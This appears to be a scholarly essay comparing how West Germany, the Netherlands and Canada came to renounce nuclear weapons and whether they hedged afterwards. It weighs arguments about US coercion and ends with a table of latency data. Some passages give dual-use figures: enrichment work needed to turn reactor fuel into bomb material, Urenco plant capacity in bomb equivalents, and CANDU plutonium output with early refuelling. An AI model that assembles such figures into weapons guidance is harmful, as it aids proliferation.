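In 1954 West Germany promised not to produce atomic, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. Its allies had made the promise a condition for letting it rearm and join NATO. But the promise did not forbid West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons from other countries or helping to build them abroad.

Chancellor Konrad Adenauer started to explore those options in 1956. A NATO exercise the year before had simulated a nuclear war over the alliance's territory, with more than five million West German casualties. In July 1956, *The New York Times* reported that Admiral Arthur Radford, the most senior American officer, wanted to cut the US Army by a third. Adenauer wrote that autumn that American troops would be gone from Germany within four years. Lanoszka sees this fear as the main reason for what Adenauer did next. In October he moved Franz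 Josef Strauss from the ministry of atomic affairs to the defence ministry, and by December 1957 West Germany had joined France and Italy in a secret project to develop nuclear weapons. Charles de Gaulle cancelled it when he returned to power in June 1958. Kühn writes in *Germany and Nuclear Weapons in the 21st Century* that it is still unclear whether the project would have led to three national arsenals or a shared European one.

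West Germany did not try again, but it avoided ruling out the bomb. In 1961 President Kennedy asked Adenauer whether he would keep the 1954 promise. Adenauer said he would, but that it was legally valid only as long as circumstances remained unchanged. In private, Strauss told the physicist Otto Haxel that he was not stupid enough to think Germany could afford its own nuclear weapons, but that he wanted the capability as a bargaining chip because "you do not relinquish something like that just for nothing". American intelligence estimated in 1966 that West Germany could have a first device ready to test in about a year if it ignored inspections and political restrictions.

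West Germany was hedging before it joined the treaty, although Strauss, at least, seems to have valued the weapons option mainly for what Bonn could get by giving it up.

### Gerzhoy's case for coercion

Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, argues that American protection alone did not keep West Germany from wanting the bomb, and that Washington also had to threaten to withdraw it. The argument has four steps:

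1. A state with a powerful enemy can never be sure that its protector will stay, so it has reason to want nuclear weapons even while it is well protected.
2. To stop it, the protector must threaten to abandon it if it goes ahead.
3. The protector must also promise to stay if the ally gives in, because otherwise the ally would gain nothing by complying.
4. The threat works if the ally depends heavily on the protector for its defence.

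West Germany seems to fit. It wanted nuclear weapons even though it hosted hundreds of thousands of American troops, and it could not have held off the Soviet army without those troops. The Johnson administration then abandoned the Multilateral Force, a planned NATO fleet that would have carried nuclear missiles under crews from several countries. In Gerzhoy's account, this loss of reassurance revived Bonn's interest in the bomb, and Washington had to respond with threats.

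The main evidence is a conversation in February 1968 between Walt Rostow, President Johnson's national security adviser, and Rainer Barzel, an envoy of Chancellor Kurt Kiesinger. According to the American transcript, Rostow said that if West Germany refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty and defended itself with its own nuclear weapons, it would "tear apart the Alliance" and might well be destroyed. Gerzhoy holds that Bonn then came under unsustainable pressure to sign. He also notes that during 1967 Kiesinger went from attacking the treaty to privately assuring the Americans that West Germany would not obstruct it. However, that change preceded Rostow's warning, so it would have to be the result of earlier pressure.

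Nicholas Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, finds Gerzhoy's argument largely convincing and credits it with explaining why so many protected states have wanted the bomb, including 12 of 27 American clients during the Cold War. But Miller asks how much reassurance would have been enough. Gerzhoy first suggests that troops and consultation are enough, yet West Germany hosted plenty of troops when the end of the Multilateral Force unsettled it. Miller also asks why an ally would start a weapons program if it could expect its protector to stop it. He answers that the United States had no reputation for enforcing nonproliferation until the 1970s. This helps explain why Adenauer took the risk in 1957, but it also means Bonn had less reason to believe an American threat in 1968.

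Lanoszka rejects the argument. By 1968 Bonn had already decided against a national bomb, so Rostow was warning it against something it did not plan to do. Barzel left the warning out of his memorandum to Kiesinger about the conversation. Kiesinger never signed the treaty, and his earlier hostility to it may have been a bargaining position. Lanoszka also cites scholars, including Jonas Schneider, for the view that the Johnson administration had chosen "patience, explanation and friendly persuasion". Schneider debated the case in *The United States and West Germany's Quest for Nuclear Weapons* (Schneider and Gerzhoy 2016).

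In the late summer of 1968, about six months after Rostow's warning, Kiesinger asked the foreign ministry what would happen if West Germany did not sign. If officials believed that Washington had threatened to abandon them, the ministry's reply should mention it. In *Note requested by the Federal Chancellor*, Hauber (1968) predicted severe strain with the United States ("on whose protection we are relying"), isolation within NATO, more Soviet pressure and possible trouble importing reactor fuel. He concluded that refusing to sign would not improve West Germany's security, but he did not predict that American troops would leave or that the guarantee would end.

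Other diplomats were less worried. Wilson Center's *The Federal Republic of Germany and the NPT, 1967-1969* reports that Swidbert Schnippenkötter, the government's disarmament commissioner, expected the objective consequences to be minor. Wilhelm Grewe, the ambassador to NATO, thought the alliance would benefit if the treaty failed and that West Germany could survive the crisis if it were blamed. Both men opposed the treaty and had reason to play down the risks. Still, it would have been odd for them to argue this way if they knew of a serious threat to withdraw American protection.

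The United States had also found it hard to use its troops as leverage. In the 1960s it wanted West Germany to buy enough American arms to offset the foreign exchange cost of keeping them there, and it hinted that the troops might otherwise leave. West Germany promised $1.14 billion in a 1964 agreement but paid only $267 million in the first year. American officials could not press much harder without reviving the fear of abandonment that had led Adenauer towards the bomb. According to the Wilson Center's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the German Nuclear Question*, the State Department was also reluctant, even after the Multilateral Force had failed, to push for a nonproliferation treaty that ruled out such a force if doing so might alienate Bonn.

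West Germany signed the treaty only after the September 1969 election made Willy Brandt chancellor. Brandt wanted better relations with the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, and Moscow had made a West German signature a precondition. As foreign minister, he had told Chancellor Kiesinger in July 1968 that the credibility of their détente policy depended on it. But Kiesinger's coalition included the party of Strauss, who called the treaty "a new Versailles of cosmic dimensions" and was ready to bring down the government over it. Brandt did not need Strauss's party to govern, and he signed on 28 November 1969. According to one American document from the time, an "absence of pressure" had reduced emotional resistance in Germany.

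Lanoszka's view is more convincing, though West Germany was far from free to choose. In 1969 Kiesinger said "there is of course nothing you can do against a superpower". Egon Bahr, Brandt's closest adviser, feared that West Germany would be alone once its allies had signed. But a government can fear isolation without being threatened, and the one recorded threat may not have reached the chancellor and did not change what he did.

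### The conditions Bonn attached

West Germany signed with a statement and a long diplomatic note. IALANA's *Vorbehalte der Bundesregierung bei Unterzeichnung des NPT 1975* (2020), a page from an association of lawyers opposed to nuclear arms, reproduces part of the text. The government said it understood that:

- the treaty would apply to West Germany in the same way as to other members
- NATO or an equivalent system would continue to ensure its security
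- promises that the nuclear powers had made through the UN Security Council would cover it fully
- the treaty would not hamper the unification of Europe
- talks on nuclear disarmament would begin without delay.

Bonn was particularly worried about two articles of the UN Charter on Second World War enemy states, which Moscow said gave it a right to intervene in Germany. The US State Department's *Telegram 14146 From the Embassy in Germany to the Department of State* records Bonn's complaint that its talks with the Soviet Union had not settled the matter. Secretary of State William Rogers gave some reassurance at the signing. According to the Wilson Center, he said that the Charter gave no state the right to use force unilaterally in West Germany, and he reaffirmed the American guarantee. In the State Department text, the United States promised an "immediate" allied response to an attack. Gerzhoy's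 theory also predicts such a promise, so the promise does not settle the dispute with Lanoszka.

The conditions on civilian technology mattered more for hedging. West Germany had one of the world's most advanced nuclear industries, and its officials feared that Soviet inspectors working for the IAEA would steal industrial secrets. They wanted to keep the inspections done by Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, which included West Germany and the Netherlands. The superpowers agreed that Euratom's inspectors could carry out the IAEA's checks. They also limited the treaty's first term to 25 years, as Bonn had asked. The Wilson Center's *US Embassy Bonn Telegram 15293* (1969) shows that Bonn still would not ratify until it knew the outcome of safeguards talks between Euratom and the IAEA. The two organisations reached an agreement in 1973.

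According to Kühn, Brandt made freedom in the peaceful use of nuclear energy a condition for signing the treaty. The treaty already allowed enrichment, but Bonn wanted to ensure that inspections and export rules would not restrict it in practice. In the following years West Germany resisted American calls for tighter export controls and transferred sensitive technology to Iran, Brazil and Argentina. These exports made money but did little to bring West Germany closer to a bomb.

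Bonn also kept open the option of a European bomb. The United States accepted that if European states ever formed a federation, the federation could inherit the arsenal of Britain or France. In the 1974 ratification debate, a parliamentary spokesman for Brandt's party said this "European option" was why the party would consent to the treaty. It was a real reservation about giving up nuclear weapons, but a remote one, since France or Britain would first have to merge into a federal state.

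### Dutch centrifuges and Dutch motives

Dutch nuclear research began with a stock of natural uranium that scientists in Delft had bought in the 1930s and hidden from the German occupiers. This uranium helped the Netherlands build a joint reactor with Norway in 1951. In *Dreams of Declassification*, Kleemans presents the reactor as part of the two countries' effort to shift the limits of American nuclear secrecy. The physicist Jaap Kistemaker led the Dutch work on enrichment, and Streefland's *Jaap Kistemaker en uraniumverrijking in Nederland 1945-1962* (2017) covers its early history.

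The Dutch economics ministry wanted an industry that could design and export nuclear technology. When the United States asked the Netherlands around 1960 to classify its centrifuge research, Dutch officials saw the request as a commercial and technical matter. But the United States, which was worried about West Germany at the time, was trying to keep a cheaper route to the bomb from spreading. The request put some pressure on the Dutch but came with no known threat.

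Large gas discoveries in the early 1960s then weakened the case for nuclear power in the Netherlands. The country has built only two power reactors, of 55 and 452 megawatts, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the Netherlands*. A large enrichment plant therefore made sense only as an export business.

The Netherlands relied on NATO for its defence. Wilson Center's *Present at the Undoing* summarises the Dutch cabinet's discussions of the Multilateral Force between 1962 and 1966. Ministers hoped the force would tie the United States to Europe and keep West Germany from following France towards a national bomb. The social affairs minister, Marga Klompé, objected that it would give the Germans access to nuclear weapons. Foreign Minister Joseph Luns said the Netherlands would obstruct any nuclear force limited to continental Europe. The defence minister, Piet de Jong,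 called the Multilateral Force "inefficient, superfluous, and therefore undesirable", partly because it would take money from conventional forces. The cabinet agreed to send 20 to 25 servicemen to a test ship but never decided whether to join the force.

No known document shows that a Dutch government body sought a national bomb. The closest the cabinet came was in 1963, when Prime Minister Jan de Quay suggested that the Americans, French and Germans might form a nuclear consortium and that the Dutch should join to avoid being left out. The Netherlands would then have had a share in an allied force rather than a force of its own. However, the cabinet discussions were mostly about the Multilateral Force, so a secret military study might not have come up in them.

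The Dutch took an early interest in a non-proliferation treaty. Max van der Stoel, a junior foreign minister in 1965 and 1966, used the negotiations to shift control of nuclear policy from officials who thought mainly in terms of the balance of power to those who trusted law and inspections. The Netherlands also helped give smaller allies a voice in NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, the consultative body created in place of a shared nuclear force. It signed the NPT on 20 August 1968, 15 months before West Germany. Hauber expected that the Dutch might try to make their own inspection agreement with the IAEA, against Euratom's advice, if Bonn refused to sign.

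Despite this enthusiasm, the Netherlands kept American nuclear weapons on its soil. NTI estimates that Volkel air base holds 10 to 20 American bombs, which Dutch F-35s would carry in a war. The Netherlands was the only NATO member to take part in negotiations on a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but it voted against the treaty because it considered the American weapons essential to its security. Having allied weapons at hand made it easier for the Netherlands to renounce a national bomb, but West Germany had them too.

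### The Treaty of Almelo

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany, which had each been developing centrifuges, signed the Treaty of Almelo on 4 March 1970, the day before the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force. According to Bannink's *URENCO 1970‒2020*, enrichment had until then been mainly a monopoly of the United States and the Soviet Union. The new company, Urenco, offered European power stations another supplier of enriched uranium. It also spared West Germany from having to build a national plant, which would probably have alarmed its neighbours.

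The three countries own Urenco in equal shares, and power companies hold the German share. A joint committee of the three governments supervises the company and must agree unanimously on matters such as transferring the technology to another country. The dissertation *Percepties van verantwoordelijkheid*, which draws on Dutch foreign ministry files, describes export control and nonproliferation policy as a responsibility the three states took on together. Later treaties brought in the United States and France, according to Urenco Deutschland, the company's German subsidiary. Commercial production began at Almelo, in the Netherlands, in 1981, and at Gronau, in West Germany, in 1985.

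The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *URENCO enrichment capacity expansion plans* (2026) gives the capacity of both plants. The reactor and bomb equivalents below again assume 140,000 SWU for a large reactor's yearly fuel and 5,000 SWU for an implosion bomb.

| | Almelo, Netherlands | Gronau, Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity in January 2025 | 5.1 million SWU a year | 3.6 million SWU a year |
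| Planned expansion | To about 6.6 million by 2030 | Probably by about 0.3 million |
| Large reactors it could supply | About 36 | About 26 |
| Implosion bombs a year, in theory | About 1,000 | About 720 |
| Power reactors in the country | One, of 482 megawatts | None since April 2023 |

The Dutch government plans up to four more reactors. Even if all four were of the largest size under discussion for the first two, they would use less than a fifth of Almelo's present capacity. But Urenco's enrichment plants serve a world market, and the company reports orders worth €21.3 billion, with contracts running into the 2040s.

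A government that wanted to use its Urenco plant for weapons would first have to seize it from its partners. It would break both the Treaty of Almelo and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it would lose the export business. Inspectors and the other owners would notice almost at once, so the government could not prepare in secret. Urenco's centrifuges are made at Almelo, and the Dutch would presumably stop delivering them to Germany. These obstacles make a shared plant a weaker national hedge than its capacity suggests.

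The obstacles are mostly political, though, and the centrifuges would stay where they are. Gronau produces almost 10,000 SWU a day. Enriching finished reactor fuel into enough uranium for a bomb takes about 1,450 SWU, in theory less than four hours' output. Rearranging the centrifuges would take far longer, but a government willing to accept the political consequences would not need to hold the plant for long. Joint ownership therefore works better against a slow or secret move towards the bomb than against an open one in an emergency.

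Sharing the technology also gave more people access to it. In the 1970s the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, who was working for a Dutch centrifuge subcontractor, stole designs for use in Pakistan's weapons program. His theft shows that even latency acquired under little pressure can help other countries get the bomb.

### The German and Dutch debates since 2025

Germany closed its last three power reactors in April 2023. Kühn finds it puzzling that the link between nuclear energy and weapons played no part in the phase-out decisions, and calls the result an end to German latency. His explanation is that after the Cold War a fallback option no longer seemed necessary, credible or politically viable. But Gronau is still running and is licensed for 4.5 million SWU a year, so Germany is still a latent state by Sagan's definition, which ignores intentions. Its indifference to the military value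 of its reactors is nonetheless good evidence that it was not hedging.

Doubts about American protection have since revived the subject. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, Chancellor Friedrich Merz said he had begun talks with French President Emmanuel Macron on European nuclear deterrence. In *German Nuclear Independence from Washington?*, Payne (2026) also records calls for German nuclear weapons from some members of the far-right Alternative for Germany and from Brigadier General Frank Pieper, a strategist at the armed forces' staff college, who wants tactical ones. One survey found Germans evenly split on whether their country needs its own nuclear weapons, while others found a majority against.

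Payne doubts that Germany will leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty under present conditions. Germany is also bound by the 1990 agreement that allowed it to reunify, in which it renounced nuclear weapons again. A government that wanted to leave the treaty could point to the 1969 statement, which assumed that NATO or something equivalent would keep protecting Germany. For now, Merz is seeking a role in French deterrence, much as Adenauer's successors sought one in NATO's.

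The Dutch debate is smaller. IO+'s *Can the Netherlands become a nuclear power, alone or with others?*, a 2025 opinion piece on a technology news site, considers both a national bomb and a joint one with other European countries. Its author writes about hydrogen and transport, so it is weak evidence of government thinking. The cities of Amsterdam and The Hague have endorsed the treaty banning nuclear weapons, and in 2018 the Dutch parliament called for more concrete steps towards disarmament. If the Netherlands ever reconsidered nuclear weapons, it would be better placed than Germany because it has the larger enrichment plant and the centrifuge factory.

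### The pair on the two scales

| Pressure scale, treaty entry | West Germany | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Signed and ratified | 28 November 1969; 2 May 1975 | 20 August 1968; 2 May 1975 |
| Specific threat | Rostow's warning of February 1968, mainly against building a bomb | None found |
| Who applied pressure | The United States and the Soviet Union | The United States, by asking for secrecy about centrifuges |
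| Conduct afterwards | No signature until the government changed | Signed early |
| Result | Low-pressure, but disputed | Low-pressure |

| Hedging scale, after entry | West Germany, later Germany | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Enrichment or reprocessing plants | Strong: Gronau, and reprocessing in the 1970s | Strong: Almelo |
| 2. Secret or undeclared work | None known | None known |
| 3. Statements and papers on keeping the option | Partial until 1975, because of the European option; since then mostly from outside government | None found in government |
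| 4. Limits beyond the treaty's minimum | Partial: shared ownership, and pledges in 1954 and 1990 that the allies required | Partial: shared ownership |

The 1954 promise is hard to place on the pressure scale. West Germany had not yet regained its sovereignty and could hardly refuse, so the promise was less free than its signature of the treaty fifteen years later. Bonn was also quicker to try to get around it. Adenauer turned towards the bomb after reports of American troop cuts in 1956, and those reports explain the timing better than resentment of a two-year-old promise, although the sequence might suggest that coercion led to hedging.

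The two countries now have very similar facilities, and the Netherlands, which faced less pressure, has the larger plant. Enrichment capacity is therefore weak evidence about the effects of coercion here. West Germany differs in the evidence of its intent, most of which dates from before 1968. Its interest in a bomb peaked in 1957 and 1958, ten years before Rostow's warning, and it had no weapons program when it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If American pressure affected West German hedging at all, it more likely reduced it than caused it.

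The two countries are also less alike than their alliance and their technology suggest. West Germany had almost five times as many people as the Netherlands, bordered the Soviet bloc, and claimed to speak for a divided nation. It was strong enough to resent ranking below Britain and France, whereas the Dutch had never expected to equal them. Germany's past also put it under suspicion whatever it did. In 1964 Johnson told the British prime minister that unless they settled West Germany's nuclear status, some teenager there might grow up to be a "little Hitler". Washington focused so much on Bonn partly because of this history and partly because Bonn had already tried to get the bomb. A Dutch government with the same record might have received the same warning.

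Korda (2018) argues that allies are likely to hedge when a protector relies on reassurance alone or on threats alone. West Germany received much reassurance and some pressure, and it hedged little after ratifying, as Korda would expect. But the Netherlands did not hedge either, though it received reassurance with almost no pressure. An ally that had never wanted its own bomb evidently did not need to be threatened.

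## Canada's renunciation without a weapons program

Canada, like the Netherlands, never had a nuclear weapons program, though it could have started one earlier than almost any other country. It helped make the first atomic bombs, and in September 1945 it started the first reactor outside the United States. It signed the NPT on 23 July 1968 and ratified it on 8 January 1969. For fifteen years after that, some of its forces still had American nuclear warheads.

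### What the war left behind

In 1942 Britain wanted to move its nuclear laboratory out of reach of German bombers. Canada had uranium and the only uranium refinery in North America. C. D. Howe, the munitions minister, agreed to take the laboratory, and the scientists moved from Cambridge to Montreal. *Atomic Middle Power* (Khazaeli, 2018) describes how Howe had agents secretly buy up the mining company Eldorado, share by share, because he expected uranium to stay valuable after the war. Chalmers Mackenzie, who ran the National Research Council, recalled that the promise of peacetime atomic energy had been "the deciding consideration" in joining the project.

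Canada had the knowledge and the uranium for a bomb in 1945, but it gained the means to produce bomb material only a few years later. Khazaeli somewhat overstates its position in holding that it had the industry and the expertise to build a bomb by the end of the war. The first reactor, ZEEP, was a small prototype that tested whether natural uranium and heavy water could sustain a chain reaction, according to the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *Canada's historical role in developing nuclear weapons* (2012). Its successor at Chalk River, the NRX, could make plutonium in useful amounts, but it started up only in 1947, and the laboratory that extracted the plutonium also came after the war.

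### Why Canada did not want a bomb

On 5 December 1945 Howe told Parliament that "we have no intention of manufacturing atomic bombs". Sources disagree on whether this reflected a deliberate decision. Khazaeli finds no record of a significant debate and concludes that ministers never seriously considered a bomb. Sisto's *Canada and the Nuclear Arms Race* (1997) quotes a 1977 report in which Arthur Steiner says that the cabinet made a conscious decision after an extensive discussion on 17 November 1945. Howe's statement fits either account. Sisto searched parliamentary debates, defence papers and officers' memoirs and found no later attempt to reopen the question. Neither Khazaeli nor Sisto describes anything like Sweden's policy of "freedom of action".

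Sisto attributes Canada's renunciation mainly to American protection. In 1938 President Roosevelt promised that the United States would not "stand idly by" if another empire threatened Canada, and geography made the promise credible. Warning time would have been so short that Washington would have had to treat an attack on Toronto as a possible attack on New York. In a 1974 survey that Sisto cites, 77 per cent of Americans favoured military intervention to defend Canada, compared with 39 per cent for Western Europe. Canadian leaders therefore had little reason to fear the abandonment that had worried Park and Adenauer and pushed them towards nuclear weapons.

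Khazaeli objects that this explanation assumes Canada chose between American protection and its own bomb, when geography had left it no choice about the protection. That fairly describes what ministers were thinking, but they might have considered a bomb much more seriously if Canada had been more exposed.

Canada also had no enemy of its own. The Soviet Union had no bomb until 1949, and afterwards its most likely reason to attack Canada was a war with the United States. Marcel Cadieux, a Canadian diplomat, argued that making nuclear weapons would invite Soviet retaliation and leave the country less secure. Sisto doubts that this mattered much, because the radar stations and air bases in Canada already made it a target.

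Cost is a weaker explanation. Canada had the world's sixth-highest output per person in 1950, and Khazaeli points out that much poorer countries, such as Pakistan and North Korea, later built bombs. But those countries badly wanted the bomb, and a government that saw little use for it could reasonably have found even an affordable program too expensive.

Khazaeli argues that Canada renounced nuclear weapons because it had no ambition to be a great power. Canadian ministers hardly reacted when the United States cut off nuclear cooperation in 1946, whereas the British were furious, and Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin insisted on a bomb with "a bloody Union Jack on top of it". Khazaeli rejects the popular explanation that Canadians found nuclear weapons abhorrent, because Canada's reputation as a peacekeeper came from the Suez crisis of 1956, a decade after Howe's statement, and Canada was meanwhile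 supplying its allies' weapons programs.

Sisto also argues that prestige mattered, because Canada came to see refusing the bomb as a sign of independence from Washington. The evidence for this comes mostly from 1955 onwards, so prestige may explain why Canada continued to forgo the bomb but not why it first did so.

Britain is the best comparison for Canada. Both countries were allied with the United States and had worked on the Manhattan Project, but Britain built a bomb despite having a weaker economy, which is evidence against cost as the main reason for Canada's restraint. Britain was also closer to the Soviet army and had an empire to maintain, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of threat and ambition.

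### Uranium for allied bombs, warheads for Canadian forces

Although Canada built no nuclear weapons, it exported material for its allies' weapons. It sold uranium for American and British weapons until 1965, enough for 15,000 bombs by one estimate that Khazaeli cites. Between 1959 and 1964 it also sent the United States used fuel containing about 252 kilograms of plutonium, according to the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission. At 6 kilograms a bomb, that was enough for about forty bombs. The Americans extracted the plutonium in South Carolina and blended it into their weapons stocks. In 1965 Ottawa restricted all nuclear exports to peaceful uses.

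By then Canada's own forces had nuclear weapons. Prime Minister John Diefenbaker had agreed to buy American Bomarc anti-aircraft missiles, which were useless without nuclear warheads, but he put off accepting the warheads for years while Washington pressed him hard. In January 1963 the retiring NATO commander, General Lauris Norstad, said publicly in Ottawa that Canada was failing to meet its obligations. Diefenbaker's government fell the next month, and his successor, Lester Pearson, took the warheads. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Canada and Nuclear Weapons* gives the following numbers and dates.

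| Weapon | Where | Warheads | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest John artillery rocket | West Germany | 16 | 1964–70 |
| Bombs for Starfighter aircraft | Europe | Estimated at 90 to 210 | 1964–72 |
| Bomarc anti-aircraft missile | Ontario and Quebec | 56 missiles | 1960–72, at first without warheads |
| Genie air-to-air rocket | Canada | Disputed | 1965–84 |

Each weapon required the consent of both governments, and the United States kept custody of the warheads. Canada could therefore say it had not received control over nuclear weapons, which the NPT forbids. In 1982, while Genie rockets were still in service, Canadian diplomatic talking points stated that Canada was "not now and never has been a nuclear power". Colbourn and Sayle, in *Canada Has a Nuclear History, Too, Eh?*, compare such officials to Victorians who kept quiet in public about what they did eagerly in private.

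Pearson came close to calling the American warheads a substitute for hedging, but nobody in Ottawa was proposing a Canadian deterrent. In a letter of February 1963, which Sisto reproduces, he wrote that accepting the warheads helped the western allies to "share in a single nuclear deterrent rather than develop individual deterrents of their own". He had opposed the warheads until the month before, opinion polls favoured them, and he had an election to win. The letter is better evidence of how he defended his change of mind than of a choice between American weapons and Canadian ones.

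The American warheads could substitute for a Canadian bomb in a war that Canada fought beside the United States, but they could not serve as a hedge against losing American protection, because the United States could have taken them back. If having them had suppressed Canadian interest in building a bomb, that interest should have appeared when they left. Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau gave up most of them by 1972, and Canada built no nuclear weapons to replace them.

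### A reactor that needs no enrichment

Canada's wartime work also shaped its power stations. In a reactor, neutrons have to slow down before they can readily split more uranium-235. Ordinary water slows them but absorbs some, so light-water reactors need enriched fuel. Heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, absorbs far fewer. Canada's CANDU power reactor uses heavy water and can therefore run on natural uranium, which Canada had plenty of, so the country never needed an enrichment plant.

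The CANDU still produces plutonium. It gets much less energy from each tonne of fuel than a light-water reactor, so it uses far more fuel. A 650-megawatt unit discharges roughly 95 tonnes a year, a little under 0.4 per cent of it plutonium. That is about 350 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for more than forty bombs by the IAEA's yardstick of 8 kilograms each. Operators also refuel a CANDU while it is running, so they could remove fuel early, while its plutonium is still weapons-grade, without a shutdown that outsiders would notice.

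The plutonium for India's 1974 explosion came from a Canadian research reactor of the same model that Canada sold to Taiwan. The Canadian Encyclopedia is therefore wrong to say that Canada has designed its reactors so that they cannot be used to make weapons. India's test led Ottawa to impose stricter terms on customers such as South Korea.

Canada has no plant to extract the plutonium. The laboratory at Chalk River processed NRX fuel until 1954, about fifteen years before Canada joined the treaty. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission does not explain why processing stopped. The later sales suggest one advantage of stopping, since Canada could sell used fuel whole and leave the extraction to the Americans. Canada has not built a reprocessing plant since joining the treaty and has little commercial reason to. Fresh uranium is cheap, and a plant would have to process more than twice as much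 CANDU fuel as light-water fuel to recover the same amount of plutonium. In recent years, Canada came closest in 2021, when the federal government gave C$50.5 million to Moltex, a company developing a way to recycle used CANDU fuel in New Brunswick.

The Wohlstetter team's 1977 estimate that Canada was about a year from a bomb is right only if Canada could have built an extraction plant within that year. It might have been able to build a small, crude one, and it also had a large stock of used fuel and people who knew the chemistry.

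Canada and Sweden both chose heavy-water reactors, but these supported a weapons option only in Sweden, where military planners wanted the plutonium. The choice of reactor mainly affects which sensitive plants a government can plausibly call civilian. A country with light-water reactors can say that an enrichment plant will secure its fuel supply. A country with only CANDUs lacks that argument and also has a poor excuse for reprocessing, so a move towards either would attract attention early. Canada may soon have a better argument for enrichment, because Ontario is building light-water reactors at Darlington that will need enriched fuel.

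### A Canadian deterrent in the debate of 2025 and 2026

For eighty years Canada's restraint rested on an ally that nobody expected to become a threat. That changed when President Trump began talking about making Canada the 51st American state. In the Liberal leadership debate of February 2025, former deputy prime minister Chrystia Freeland called for closer security ties with France and Britain, noting that both have nuclear weapons, as Wakerell-Cruz reports in *Chrystia Freeland says Trump is 'threatening our sovereignty'*. A lecturer at Concordia University wrote in the magazine Policy Options that an alarming number of students and colleagues had asked about a Canadian bomb to deter Trump. The lecturer thought Canada had the skills and facilities to build a bomb but no workable way to turn them into a deterrent.

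The most senior figure to raise the idea was Wayne Eyre, a retired general and former chief of the defence staff. He told an Ottawa audience on 2 February 2026 that Canada should not acquire nuclear weapons at the moment, but that it should not rule them out and might never have true strategic independence without them. *Na nuke of the north*, an article in The Blaze, a partisan American outlet, quotes him as adding: "If conditions change, we've got the civilian infrastructure. We've got the scientists." A government that adopted this view and maintained the infrastructure to keep a weapons option open would be hedging, but Eyre no longer holds office and Canada has its reactors for other reasons.

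The government rejected the idea the next day. Defence Minister David McGuinty said that Canada had "absolutely no intention" of acquiring nuclear weapons, citing its treaty commitments, and promised more conventional arms. The leader of the opposition Bloc Québécois agreed, according to paNOW's *Ottawa remains opposed to acquiring nuclear weapons, minister says* (2026). In April the Canadian delegate told the NPT's review conference that the treaty had become "load-bearing" as other arms control agreements lapsed, in a statement Global Affairs Canada published as *11th Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation* (2026).

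The argument continued outside government, where a newspaper columnist wrote that Eyre was right and Whitlock (2026) replied in *Abrogation of our non-proliferation leadership would destroy the Nuclear Non-proliferation Treaty*. Meyer (2026) judged in *Canada and the New Nuclear Peril* that Canada's non-nuclear status had not faced such questioning since the country ratified the treaty.

Concern about the United States has since reached the top of the government. On 23 September 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney told *The New York Times* that Ottawa had studied the possibility of American military action in Canada. McGuinty played this down the next day, saying all militaries analyse such risks, according to The Canadian Press' *Defence minister downplays PM's comments on prospect of U.S. military action* (2026). MacDonald (2026) reports in *‘Small probability’* that Eyre called the risk remote.

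Canada's renunciation, which it made under little pressure, has therefore survived at least the first two years of a sharp change in threat. This is a weak test of Canada's commitment, because a bomb would do little against this particular threat. Lanoszka says in Global News' *Canada has no nuclear weapons. After Trump’s Greenland threats, should it?* that Canada would probably have to buy delivery systems from American suppliers, and that Washington would be very reluctant to support an independent program. Canada would also be most vulnerable while it was still building the weapon. Ministers may be refusing out of conviction, or because they see that an attempt would fail.

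### Canada on the two scales

| Pressure scale | Treaty entry, 1968–69 |
|---|---|
| Specific threat | None found |
| Who applied pressure | No one over entry; the United States had earlier pressed Canada to accept American warheads |
| Conduct afterwards | Signed and ratified early, with no weapons program to stop |
| Result | Low-pressure |

| Hedging scale, after entry | Score | Main evidence |
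|---|---|---|
| 1. Enrichment or reprocessing plants | Absent | None built or ordered; public money for one recycling proposal |
| 2. Secret or undeclared work | None known | |
| 3. Statements and papers on keeping the option | Absent in government | Eyre's remarks in 2026, after leaving office |
| 4. Limits beyond the treaty's minimum | Partial | Wider IAEA inspection rights since 2000 and the return of the American warheads, but no pledge to forgo enrichment or reprocessing |

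Canada has the cleanest record of the six states on the first three signs, but it is weak evidence that gentle treatment prevents hedging. The United States had no Canadian weapons program to threaten, and its strongest pressure on Canada over nuclear weapons was aimed at getting Canada to accept them.

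## What studies of many countries show

Six countries are too few to separate the effect of coercion from the other differences between them. Larger samples might help, but none of the studies discussed here compares how much states hedged after joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty under threat with how much they hedged after joining freely. The closest studies examine which states could make bomb material, whether the fear of sanctions stops weapons programs, and what leads a state to acquire enrichment or reprocessing. Their data do not include how each state came to join the treaty.

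### Enrichment and reprocessing in 31 states

In *Almost nuclear*, Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015) introduced a dataset of nuclear latency covering 1939 to 2012. It lists the world's known enrichment and reprocessing facilities and records when each one operated, how large it was, whether it served civilian or military purposes, whether the IAEA inspected it, and whether the state built it in secret or with foreign help. By their count, 31 states became able to make nuclear weapons and 10 of those went on to do so.

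The dataset sorts facilities into three sizes. A laboratory facility tests whether a process works, a pilot plant precedes an industrial one, and a commercial plant runs at industrial scale. Laboratory facilities are the hardest to code because very small ones look much like ordinary research labs. Fuhrmann and Tkach therefore flagged the sites where they were unsure whether any enrichment or reprocessing had taken place.

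*Reactive Latency*, McKinney's 2019 undergraduate thesis at Duke University, uses the dataset to tabulate the years in which each state had a facility running. The last column below counts calendar years from the year of ratification through 2012.

| | Laboratory scale or larger | Pilot scale or larger | Latent years as a treaty member |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1979–82, 1990–2012 | Never | 27 of 38 |
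| Taiwan | 1976–77 | Never | 2 of 43 |
| Sweden | 1954–72 | Never | 3 of 43 |
| West Germany, later Germany | 1964–2012 | 1967–2012 | 38 of 38 |
| Netherlands | 1973–2012 | 1973–2012 | 38 of 38 |
| Canada | 1944–56, 1990–93 | 1944–56 | 4 of 44 |

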